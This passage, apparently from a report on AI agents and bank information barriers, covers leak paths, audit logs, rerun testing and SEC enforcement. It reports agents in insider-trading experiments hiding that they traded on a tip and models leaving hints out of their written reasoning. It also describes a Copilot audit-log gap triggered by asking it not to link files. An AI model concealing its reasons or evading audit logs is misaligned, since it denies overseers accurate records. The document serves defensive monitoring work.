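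Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, found no case in which messages accidentally let a reader infer a secret they did not disclose. They checked 179,098 messages and combinations of messages. Their judge model reported 550 such cases, but they rejected every one on inspection. However, many of the secrets were exact values, such as a salary or an account number. A trader needs only to guess whether there is a deal, which takes far less information.

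### Figures that carry the secret

Some figures have to cross the barrier for the bank to function. Say the bank will accept a total exposure of $50 million to Company A, and its risk system sets the trading desk's limit as

L = 50 − E,

where E is everything the rest of the bank has at stake. When the advisers' side commits $30 million to finance the bid, the desk's limit falls overnight to $20 million. The trader's agent may read its own limit, and it can subtract.

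Credit scores, loan prices and forecasts calculated from restricted data can reveal that data in the same way. A strict label on the data would also apply to anything calculated from it, so it would hide the trading limit from the traders, who can't trade without it. In practice, someone exempts the limit from the label, usually without considering what a change in the limit would reveal.

Publishing the limit in steps of $25 million would hide small commitments but not this one. A better solution is to keep a central reserve for deals, so the desk's limit doesn't have to change when a deal begins. The reserve costs money because the bank leaves some of its capacity unused most of the time.

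### Refusals that reveal what they protect

Banks keep a restricted list of companies whose shares their traders may not buy or sell. If the agent tries to buy shares in Company A and the order system refuses, the trader learns that Company A is on the list. How much she can infer from this depends on why the bank puts companies on it.

Suppose the desk follows 500 companies, of which 5 are in secret deals. Before the refusal, the chance that Company A is one of the 5 is 1%. If the list contains only those 5, the refusal raises the chance to 100%. If the list also contains 15 companies for unrelated reasons, such as a legal cap on the bank's holdings, the chance rises only to 5/20, or 25%. The other entries help hide the deals, as long as the refusal message is the same for all 20 companies.

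Agents make this worse because they check so many companies. A trader may try to buy shares in only a few companies a day, but an agent that checks all 500 before it proposes a portfolio compiles the whole list as a by-product. The bank can reduce this by checking only orders that a trader has decided to place, though this wastes some work.

An agent can refuse a request and still reveal the protected data in its refusal. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, counted 52 leaks in 895 trials in which someone tried to get protected data out of an agent. Twenty-seven of those leaks were in refusals.

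A model's scores can also reveal an answer that it withholds. In *TUPLE-Bench* (2026), a model chooses among sixteen possible answers and a "withhold" option, and gives each a score. Even when it correctly selects "withhold", its scores for the sixteen answers can single out the protected one. A bank should therefore remove the scores whenever its agent withholds an answer.

### Relays in which nobody sees the whole path

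An adviser's agent asks the legal team's agent to prepare for a shareholder vote at Company A. The legal agent asks a data agent for the company's shareholder register by Friday. The data agent, which serves the whole bank, moves Company A to the top of its list of urgent updates. The trader's agent reads that list every morning. Each agent has a good reason for its request, and each check covers only one step, which is permitted.

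*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses chains of this kind, in which later agents have no direct access to the information earlier ones hold. Leakage can still build up because each agent works from output that the secret has already influenced. Lee and Lee acknowledge the same gap in their own design, which evaluates each action separately and so can't detect a forbidden result made of permitted steps. It also doesn't inspect what one agent tells another in a prompt.

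Most measured relays are simpler, with one agent telling another too much. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, which gave 4,979 usable runs. Two agents shared each task. Their messages to each other contained information the task didn't need in 68.8% of runs, and the final answer did in 27.2%. In 41.7% of runs, the agents leaked information in their messages but not in the final answer, so anyone who read only the answers would have missed the leak.

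El Yagoubi and colleagues counted any unnecessary detail as a leak, even when it passed between two agents on the same team. For an information barrier, a detail matters only if it reaches an agent on the other side. Ogundoyin and Ikram came closer to measuring this by taking 485 of the same scenarios and adding agents that had no right to the secret, but no attacker.

| Arrangement | Runs in which the secret reached an added agent |
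|---|---|
| The original two agents | 0%, because there was no added agent |
| Seven agents, one coordinating the rest | 35.3% |
| Seven agents, all able to talk to one another | 44.1% |
| Seven agents in a hierarchy | 49.9% |

The share of runs with any leak stayed between about 61% and 63%. The extra agents mainly changed who received the information.

These figures come from one model, Qwen3-32B, and one piece of coordinating software. With other models, the rates for the larger teams ranged from about 9% to 66%. Results also differed by software. In the hierarchy, when the secret had to pass through at least one intermediary, it reached the added agents in 60.3% of runs under LangGraph and 2.8% under AutoGen. LangGraph keeps earlier material in a shared state that later agents can read, which probably explains much of the difference. *PRISM* (2026) describes the same weakness in software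 engineering, where a secret in a shared context can reappear in a later agent's output after it is no longer relevant to the task.

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most careful model in these tests, forwarded identifiers such as account numbers in at most 3.7% of cases, but it forwarded confidential strategy in 27.6% and internal notes in 36.4%. A takeover plan is more like confidential strategy or internal notes than an account number.

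### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Asking the agent why it bought the shares is an easy test but an unreliable one. In the insider-trading experiments by Onyame and colleagues, agents that had traded on the tip usually hid that fact. A model can also leave out the real reason when it has no incentive to hide it.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and compliance staff could read it. In 2025, Anthropic tested how complete this working is by giving two models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its working 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

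One hint contained the answer and a message that the model had "gained unauthorized access to the system", and left the model to decide whether to use the answer. Claude admitted using hints from the group that included this one 41% of the time, and R1 did so 19% of the time. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is complete. Further training on hard problems raised the rate of admission at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

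Answering quiz questions is very different from trading, and a harder task might force a model to write down what it relies on. The DeepSeek figures are also uncertain, because a later replication did not reproduce them and the results changed considerably depending on which model judged the explanations. The replication also found that newer models still follow hints.

An agent's working is a better guide than its final answer to whether it used information it should not hold. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found an acknowledgement of the hint in 87.5% of open-weight reasoning models' working, compared with 28.6% of their answers. A bank that can obtain the working should therefore keep it. A reference to the deal in the working is strong evidence of a breach, but the absence of one does very little to show that no breach occurred.

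### Running the agent with and without the secret

A better method is to rerun the agent without the memo, as in the first section, and see whether its behaviour changes. If a filter failed and a trader's agent bought shares in Company A after receiving the memo, the bank could use reruns to test whether the memo influences such decisions. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) points out, for a property closely related to noninterference, that a violation can be shown only by comparing a pair of runs. Because a model's choices vary from run to run, the bank needs many pairs.

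1. The bank restores everything else that went into the decision, from the search results to the model version.
2. It replaces the agent's tools with simulations, so that no order reaches the market. *AgentSentry* (2026) does this to detect planted instructions. It reruns an agent without side effects, with the user's request masked, the suspect content cleaned, or both, and compares the actions that the agent proposes.
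3. It prepares two contexts. One contains the memo, and the other contains an equally long memo about a company with no deal.
4. It runs the two versions in random order.
5. It counts an outcome chosen in advance, such as a purchase of Company A's shares.

The third and fourth steps guard against errors that researchers have made. Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, at first swapped in texts of different lengths. This shifted all the later text, which can change a model's output whatever the swapped text contains. Ogundoyin and Ikram had 244 pairs of runs that differed only in the secret, and at one point software could tell the two versions apart 56.6% of the time. This looked like hidden influence until they noticed that one version had always run first.

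Suppose the agent buys in 84 of 200 runs with the memo (42%) and in 60 of 200 without it (30%). If the memo made no difference, the best estimate of the common rate would be 144/400, or 36%. The gap, measured in standard errors, is

z = (0.42 − 0.30) / √(0.36 × 0.64 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.12 / 0.048 = 2.5.

Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 1.2% of the time. That is good evidence that the memo influenced the agent. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 21 percentage points.

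Smaller effects take many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% threshold, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| Purchases without the memo | Purchases with it | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 250 |
| 30% | 36% | 960 |
| 30% | 33% | 3,750 |
| 30% | 31% | 33,000 |

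The 7,500 runs needed to detect a three-point difference would cost $750 at ten cents a run. A bank can easily afford that for one suspicious trade, but probably not for every agent and every deal.

If the bank can see the probabilities the model assigns to words, it can use a more sensitive measure. Lorup tested a small model that played two roles, a proposer and a verifier, each with private notes. He kept the verifier's text fixed, swapped the proposer's private notes, and measured whether the verifier's text became less likely. It became less likely in 54.4% of cases when the roles could read each other's notes and in 13.6% when they could not. Looking for shared phrases had suggested a leak in 84% of cases even with the notes hidden, mostly because both roles were solving the same problem and wrote the same equations.

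The remaining influence came through the proposer's public statements, which the verifier was allowed to read. The model's internal representation of those statements still depended on the private notes. When Lorup blocked that path, the influence fell to exactly zero. Separate agents that exchange only text don't share internal representations, but the wording of a permitted message can still depend on a secret.

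### What the comparison cannot settle

The test measures a tendency and can't explain one past decision. In the example, the agent would have bought in 30% of runs without the memo. If the memo only ever adds purchases, it caused about 24 of the 84 purchases, or 29%. Nobody can tell whether it also caused the real purchase.

The result also covers only the secret that the bank varied, and only the places where the bank varied it. If the model's training data included the memo, or a stored note repeats it, both versions of the agent have information about the deal and the test finds no difference. The risk limit also reflects the deal in both versions, because removing the memo from the agent's context leaves the limit at $20 million. The tester would have to recalculate it as though the bank had never committed the money.

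*CascadeLedger* (2026) tests for some of these breaches by changing one hidden item at a time while leaving unchanged everything the software was entitled to see. If the software then acts differently, it depended on the hidden item, even when the recorded trace omits the access. But a tester has to list the hidden items first, so the test misses any that the tester didn't think of.

Finding no difference is only weak evidence that the memo had no effect. If the agent bought in exactly 60 of 200 runs in both versions, the true rates could still plausibly differ by up to 9 percentage points. The memo might also make the agent buy more in some situations and less in others, leaving the total unchanged. Or it might change the size or timing of an order, which a count of purchases would miss. Testing many outcomes makes false alarms more likely, and 20 independent tests at the 5% threshold have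 a 64% chance of producing at least one.

### Marker documents

An easier check is to plant a document that nobody should use. The bank could put a memo about an invented "Project Kestrel" in the advisers' folder and search the traders' side for that name. If the name turns up, information has crossed the barrier. It may have crossed harmlessly, through a backup or a list of file names, so someone has to trace the path before accusing an agent.

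Markers miss most leaks because models tend to paraphrase. In a test on 1,000 pieces of text, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that exact matching of markers raised no false alarms but caught only 8% of leaks. When they added pattern matching for data such as card numbers, and a language model to judge meaning, the share of leaks caught rose to 93%, but 4.8% of harmless texts set off false alarms. At that rate, a bank whose agents exchange 100,000 harmless messages a day would get 4,800 false alarms.

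A model may also read a marker and ignore it. Lorup planted random strings and absurd claims in the private notes, and the other role repeated none of them, whether or not it could read the notes. A bank relying on this check would have declared the system safe in both cases. A believable marker would work better, but an agent could trade on a false takeover story about a real company, so the bank should plant such stories only in a simulated copy of its systems.

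Auditors can plant markers in a model's training data too. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) trains models on fictitious 16-character secrets, teaches them to refuse to reveal the secrets, and measures which leaks a limited number of questions misses. It counts a leak only when the complete secret appears, directly or in one standard encoding. That criterion works for a password, but it would miss a sentence that reveals a planned takeover without using any words from the memo about it.

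### Checking the trades afterwards

After a company announces a takeover, compliance staff at banks already look back through trades for purchases that were unusually large, well timed or profitable. This check works no matter how the information crossed the barrier, even if nobody foresaw the route.

False alarms are the main drawback of these tests. Suppose the bank's agents make 10,000 trades in a quarter and restricted information influenced 5 of them. A check that flags 80% of those 5 trades and 1% of the others produces 4 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Some of the false alerts will look very suspicious, because an agent that reads every public filing will sometimes predict a takeover from public information alone. Rerunning the agent without the restricted information can help separate the correct alerts from the false ones, if the bank saved the contents of the agent's context.

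Surveillance also covers only trades that happened. If an agent was about to sell its shares in Company A but kept them because of the memo, there is no order to examine. If the bidder drops the bid before announcing it, there is no announcement to prompt a review of earlier trades. Compliance can cover abandoned bids by comparing trades with its own confidential list of live deals, but only if the advisers add each deal to the list as soon as talks begin.

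## Audit logs: what to record, where, and how to trust the record

The bank can rerun an agent without the deal memo only if it saved everything the agent read the first time, which is one job of the audit log. Hardly anyone opens the log on an ordinary day, so people tend to discover its gaps during an investigation, when it is too late to fill them.

### What an investigator needs to find

Suppose compliance blocks traders from a folder on Company A at 9:00 on 3 March. At 10:02 a trader's agent finds a takeover memo anyway, and two minutes later it proposes buying the shares. An investigator has to establish which agent acted, for whom and under which access grant, which version of which document it read, what entered its context, and what it did next. A full log entry might look like this.

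| Item | Entry | Component that records it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | R-5518, 3 March, 10:02:11 | Enforcement point |
| Agent | Traders' research agent, instance 12, software version 4.2 | Enforcement point |
| Principal | Trader, staff number 20417 | Enforcement point |
| Grant | G-881: search the research library for Company A until 10:10 | Enforcement point |
| Document | D-90412, version 3 | Search index |
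| Decision | Allowed, using permissions copied at 8:00 | Search index |
| Context | Passages 4 and 5, added before model call 6 | Agent's software |
| Model | Version requested and version the provider reported | Agent's software |
| Next action | Proposed order for 20,000 shares in Company A, 10:04:37 | Order system |

The "Decision" line shows that the breach happened because the index was still using permissions from an hour before compliance closed the folder. The version number matters too, because an early draft of the memo may have contained no price or date.

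Microsoft 365's audit record for Copilot covers much of this. According to Microsoft, it includes the user, the time, the agent's identity and version, the model, each file with its sensitivity label, and any policy that blocked access. Microsoft's list of common fields doesn't include the document's version or a task grant.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a fuller format. It records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, along with which rules the software checked and who approved the action. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's entry points back to the entry in the first agent's log. An investigator could use these pointers to trace an odd request for Company A's shareholder register back to the adviser who started it.

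Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. In an invented incident, a text search for rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only that one. The comparison was with very plain logs, so a bank with good search tools would gain less.

TRACE, a test system described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), records both the model requested and the one the provider reports, because a provider can change which model a name refers to. It also saves the complete context before every model call and does not expose the logging software to the agent.

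Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging it, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can, in general, reconstruct it faithfully from other saved data. If so, a bank that wants this evidence has to save the reasoning when the model produces it.

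### Why the agent's own log is not enough

The agent's software is the easiest place to put a log, because the question, the context and the action all pass through it. But it records only what its programmers set it to report. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) distinguishes what an agent's software reports from what is observed on the machine. A command can appear in the agent's log without having run. If a tool opens a second file that its programmer never thought to report, that file will not appear in the agent's log.

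The official record of reads should be the log kept by the document store, or by an enforcement point in front of it. Every read goes through the store, so it can write the log entry before releasing the document and refuse the request if it can't write the entry. It also logs reads by agents the bank has forgotten about, or by a program using an agent's stolen credentials.

That record is only as reliable as the identities in it. If an agent uses a service account, the store will log the same name whichever trader or adviser the agent is working for. Search indexes, answer caches and stored notes hold their own copies of the data, and the original store does not log when an agent reads those copies. Each of them therefore has to log what it releases.

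The store's log also doesn't show what happened to a document after it was retrieved. For example, a filter may have removed the memo before it reached the model. The bank still needs the agent's log for the context and the actions that followed, but shouldn't rely on it to show that a read did not happen.

Another option is a separate program that watches the machine. Wong and Chen built one that checks at regular intervals which processes are running, so it can miss short events. It detected none of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds when it checked every half-second, and 18 of them when it checked every 20 milliseconds. A store that logs each request as it arrives does not miss short requests. Monitoring also increased running times by a median of 62% on the longest test and 409% on the shortest, though an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably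 slow down less.

### The Copilot summaries that left no trace

When a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, Microsoft 365's audit log normally showed that Copilot had read the file on the user's behalf. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was testing a feature that relied on the log when he noticed that this record was sometimes missing. He writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he could cause the fault with any file by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its answer.

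An employee about to join a competitor could have used this gap to read documents without leaving a record. Korman found it by chance while trying to make the log work, so ordinary users had probably triggered it by accident too.

Korman describes the log as empty, while Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says that the entry for the conversation lacked the name of the file. Either way, an investigator looking for everyone who had read that file would not have found the summary. By design, Microsoft logs such reads as Copilot interactions and not as ordinary file accesses by the user, so there was no separate file-access entry to check.

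Microsoft already knew about the problem. According to Korman, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, had found and disclosed it a year earlier. heise's *AI assistant* reports that Bargury described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

Korman reported the fault immediately. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft still listed his report as "reproducing". On 2 August Microsoft told him it would release a full fix on 17 August and he could publish on 18 August. He asked for a CVE number, which would have put the flaw in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Microsoft replied that it issues these when "customers need to take action to stay protected", and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically.

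Korman objected that this was not Microsoft's published policy. The company then said it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical", and so would not issue a number. He accepts that this reason matches the policy but disagrees with the policy. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers. The replies he quotes do not explain what caused the fault.

After the fix, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot for a summary that included no link or reference to the files, and the log still listed them. But Korman warns that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August may have an incomplete log. A compliance team that did not know this could wrongly clear an employee because the log showed no access.

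Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, had a similar problem soon afterwards. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, created a test agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with a list of what she had done. The log was missing four kinds of event that Microsoft had documented as logged. Someone with editing rights could have removed the agent's login requirement, switched off its conversation log, published the changes and then extracted its data anonymously.

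Microsoft fixed the logging by early October 2025. In November, Knowles's company, Datadog, found that two of the four events were missing again, and in later tests they appeared only some of the time. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

Any bank can copy Knowles's method. Each night, a test agent could read twenty known documents in different ways, including when asked not to link to them, and software could check that twenty entries appear in the audit log.

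### Hash chains

A complete log is still poor evidence if an administrator can edit it without being noticed. Engineers guard against this with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The common SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of the data gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

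In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁),

where eᵢ is entry i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. A simple version in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash for the first entry.

If someone changes entry 2 from "read the deal memo" to "read the annual report", the stored h₂ no longer matches the entry. Replacing h₂ as well doesn't hide the change, because h₃ was computed from the old value. A program that recalculates the chain will report where the first mismatch is.

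However, an administrator who controls the whole log can change entry 2 and recalculate every later hash. The bank can detect this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone the administrator can't influence, such as an outside auditor, because the rewritten log would no longer match the auditor's copy. This doesn't help with false entries that an intruder writes after taking over the logging system, because those entries get valid hashes too.

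### Merkle trees

A chain is slow to check. To show that entry 400,000 in a log of a million leads to the latest hash, an auditor has to work through the 600,000 entries after it. In the simple version above, she would also have to see their contents, which may concern other clients.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems. With eight entries, the software first hashes each one. It then hashes the results in pairs, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. The auditor holds the root. To check entry 3, she needs only three more hashes:

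1. She hashes entry 3 and combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄.
2. She combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₂₃₄.
3. She combines h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈ and compares the result with the root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of N entries needs about log₂ N hashes. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The bank could therefore prove to a client that an entry about the client's file is genuine without showing the client anyone else's entries.

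Bindschaedler and colleagues combined the two methods. Their software chains the entries, builds a tree for every 100 of them, and links each tree's root to the previous tree's root. It then publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They then tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events, at ten positions for each kind of attack.

| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and published roots |
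|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or deleting an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions for different readers | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain did not reveal changes to the last entry because no later hash covers that entry. Someone could also keep two versions of a log, each internally consistent, and a reader can detect this only by comparing her version with a published root hash.

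The full system took about 48 microseconds to record a typical event, and publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain and storage that nobody can overwrite are enough for internal audits. A public ledger is more useful when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral record keeper.

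### Finding entries that nobody wrote

Neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree can detect an event that never reached the log. If Microsoft had put Copilot's audit log in a hash chain, every hash would still have been valid despite the missing summaries, and the auditor would have certified an incomplete record. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. They suggest running the tool-call gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running, but they have not built this.

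The practical remedy is reconciliation, which means comparing logs that different components wrote independently.

| Store's log | Agent's log | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a read | Shows a read | Normal operation |
| Shows a read | Shows nothing | The agent's software didn't report it, or another program used the agent's credentials |
| Shows nothing | Shows a read | The text came from a cache or stored note, or the store's log has a gap |
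| Shows nothing | Shows nothing | No sign of the read in either log |

The first three rows also allow an estimate of the fourth. If the two logs miss events independently, the expected number missing from both is

(reads in the store's log only × reads in the agent's log only) ÷ reads in both.

If on one day 9,702 reads appear in both logs, 198 only in the store's and 98 only in the agent's, then an estimated 198 × 98 ÷ 9,702 = 2 reads appear in neither. The true number will be higher if the logs tend to miss the same events, for example because both depend on one vendor's logging service.

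Reconciliation works only if software can tell which entries belong together. Matching them by time is risky when many agents are active at once, and Wong and Chen warn that a false match can attribute one agent's actions to another. Their software makes no match if several processes fit, but it can still pick the wrong process if it missed the right one and only one other fits.

It is better for the enforcement point to give each request a number that every later component copies into its own log. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software, has conventions for recording model calls, agent steps and tool use. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) treats such tracing, along with older models of how one piece of data derives from another, as a foundation for agent logs. But the software being traced produces the trace itself, so the trace can't replace the store's log.

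When one agent hands work to another, both should log the message. *AUDITA* (2026) describes an earlier system, PeerReview, in which computers sign every message and witnesses audit their logs. The witnesses can trace any fault they detect to a particular computer, and a computer that behaved correctly can always prove that it did. This is harder across companies. A bank can log what it sent to an outside tool, but it can't observe what the tool's owner did next. *The Singapore Consensus* assigns the job of keeping logs consistent to whoever runs the software coordinating the agents.

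### Keeping the log from becoming a leak

A log that saves every context contains the deal memo, often many times. Wong and Chen warn that full records can include prompts, passwords and file contents. If the bank's general IT staff can search the log, they can read every secret the barrier protects.

Recording less content limits what the log itself can reveal. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* notes that Microsoft deliberately keeps the text of prompts and answers out of its main audit log. Where Microsoft does capture that text, an investigator may need a separate permission to read it, according to Bertram's *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (2026). But the main log includes file names, and a name like "Company A takeover timetable.docx" is enough to reveal the deal. A bank should log document numbers instead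 and keep the list that matches them to file names elsewhere.

A plain hash is not a safe substitute for a short secret either. Anyone who suspects that the secret is one of ten bidders' names can hash all ten and see which one matches. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event under its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't work out the others. But the software derives the event keys in each batch from a single batch key, so anyone who obtained that key through a court order could read the whole batch. The bank can make old contents unreadable without breaking the hash chain if it destroys both the event keys and the batch key.

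Saving everything takes a lot of space. If a model call has 200 kilobytes of context, a task takes 20 calls and the bank's agents do 10,000 tasks a day, the log grows by 40 gigabytes a day. Most of each context repeats the one before. If only 10 kilobytes are new each time, storing each passage once and referring to it afterwards cuts daily growth to about 2 gigabytes.

The bank also has to decide how long to keep the log. Microsoft keeps logs for other companies' AI applications for 180 days. If a trader's agent read the memo on 10 January and the companies announced the takeover in August, the entry would have expired in July, before anyone had a reason to look for it. For an information barrier, the retention period should therefore start when the deal becomes public or collapses, rather than when the agent reads the memo.

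Keeping logs for a long time creates legal risk. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros reports an argument by the law firm Redgrave that if a log shows Copilot opened certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files. This may include files that Copilot looked at only briefly while searching. The risk is a reason to set a deletion date for logs, but not to avoid logging.

A person or a program still has to check the log. The Indian organisations did not know that AI agents had entered their systems until the developers told them. In the opening example, software that checked each document in the agent's context against current permissions could have raised an alarm at 10:02, before the agent proposed the order.

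Anyone who reads the logs of both sides is above the barrier, so this group should be small and belong to neither side. Its members also need to be monitored, as the case of the UBS compliance officer showed. *New Audit Events Capture User Access to Purview Solutions* (Redmond, 2026) describes two new Microsoft log events that show who has opened its compliance tools. A different team should review those entries. An agent that helps compliance search the logs needs its own instance and memory, because it will read about every deal in the bank.

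### The EU's logging duty

The EU's AI Act will require AI systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. The requirement was due to apply to listed uses such as hiring and credit assessment from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is now 2 August 2028.

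Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out. Financial institutions must keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Organisations that use a high-risk system must also keep logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, draft guidance from the company BAUER GROUP.

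A bank's research agent would probably fall outside these rules unless the bank also used it for something like credit decisions. For high-risk systems, Article 12 requires logging of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, with a detailed minimum list only for certain biometric systems. It does not specifically require a record of which documents an agent read, and it does not require hash chains. A draft internet standard links hash-chained agent logs to the Act's logging article, according to *AUDITA*.

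*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls will not satisfy the article when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is only an interpretation of the law, but the argument applies well to information barriers, because a log of tool calls would not show whether the compliance officer who approved a release understood it.

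### Reading is not using

In the opening example, the log proves that two passages of the memo were in the agent's context when it proposed buying shares in Company A, but not that they influenced the proposal. The log would look the same if the agent had reached its conclusion from public filings. To estimate the memo's influence, the bank would have to rerun the agent with and without the memo.

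A complete log with no entry for the memo doesn't prove that the agent was unaware of the deal, since it could also have learned of it through training or a changed risk limit. If the client asks whether its secret influenced the bank's trades, the bank can use the log to identify which agents opened the file, but not what they did with the information.

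## What the law requires and who answers for a breach

If a trader's agent reads the takeover memo and then buys shares in Company A, the bank may never find out whether the memo influenced the purchase. Whether or not it did, Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires brokers and dealers to establish, maintain and enforce written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent the misuse of MNPI. A firm can therefore break the law even if nobody has traded on MNPI.

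### A duty to have working controls

This duty dates from 1988, according to Mondaq's *SEC Charges Broker-Dealer for Failure to Protect Against Insider Trading by Employees*. In the case it describes, a broker used a customer's confidential information to buy shares in a company that a private equity firm was acquiring. The SEC charged the broker with insider trading and separately charged the broker's employer with having inadequate controls. Investment advisers have a nearly identical duty, whose text appears in OpenJurist's *Prevention of misuse of nonpublic information*.

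A bank can fail to establish a policy by connecting an agent to its document store with no rule about deal files. It can fail to maintain one by letting the search index use permissions from before the barrier went up. If the policy gives each side its own agent but traders routinely borrow the advisers' agent, the bank is not enforcing it.

Because the standard is reasonableness, neither a single leak nor a clean record settles whether a bank violated the law. *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (Michael, Griswold and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts judge reasonableness partly by what other firms do. Firms have not yet settled on a common practice for AI tools, so no checklist can guarantee that a bank complies.

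### SEC v. Virtu

Virtu Americas, a large US broker-dealer, said it kept two of its businesses apart. One executed orders for big institutional customers, usually for a commission, and the other traded for Virtu's own profit. The SEC (2023) alleged that from about January 2018 to early April 2019, practically anyone at the firm and its affiliates, including its proprietary traders, could open a database of customers' completed trades. They needed only one of two generic logins, which were widely known and often shared among staff.

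The database showed who had traded which security, whether they had bought or sold, the price and the volume. Even old trades could be misused, because large investors often spread a purchase over several days. A Virtu trader who saw a fund buying a company's shares all Monday could buy some on Tuesday morning, before the fund's next orders raised the price.

The SEC did not allege that anyone had done this. It alleged that Virtu did not know which employees were opening the database and so could not test for misuse, according to Sidley's *US SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023). Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025) reports that the SEC also said Virtu had found weaknesses in August 2018 but had not fixed them until the following April. In a second set of claims, the SEC accused Virtu of misleading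 customers by telling them that only employees who needed the data could see it.

Virtu Financial (2023), the parent company, replied that the access was "hypothetical". It said it had found the problem itself while moving an acquired company's data into a single database, and had voluntarily told SEC examiners about it in 2019. The company added that none of the more than 30,000 documents it gave investigators indicated improper use. It also suggested that the lawsuit was a response to its public criticism of SEC proposals.

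Virtu has a point that punishing a firm for a fault it reported may discourage others from reporting theirs. Its argument that there is no evidence of misuse is less persuasive. When many people share a login, the log can't show which of them used it, so the fault left the firm without much of the evidence that could have cleared it. At a hearing in August 2024, a lawyer for the SEC suggested that Virtu might not know whether anyone had exploited the flaws (Lee, 2024, *As SEC Sues Virtu For Allowing Access to MNPI Motions to Dismiss*).

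Judge John Koeltl let the whole case proceed. Both sides' lawyers had agreed that no earlier decision on Section 15(g) directly applied, according to National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025). The parties settled before trial. On 2 December 2025 the court permanently barred Virtu Americas from violating Section 15(g) and ordered it to pay $2.5 million, the SEC (2025) announced. The SEC dropped its other claims against Virtu Americas and all its claims against the parent, and cannot bring them again. Virtu Americas neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

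Because the case settled, no court has decided whether a shared login is enough to violate Section 15(g). But the SEC sued under one chairman and kept this claim under the next, while dropping the claims about misleading customers. A bank should expect the same argument if its agent uses one service account for advisers and traders, because that account is also a shared login. Before telling clients that its AI tools stay within its information barriers, the bank should check that the agents' permissions support the statement.

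### Insider trading when an agent places the order

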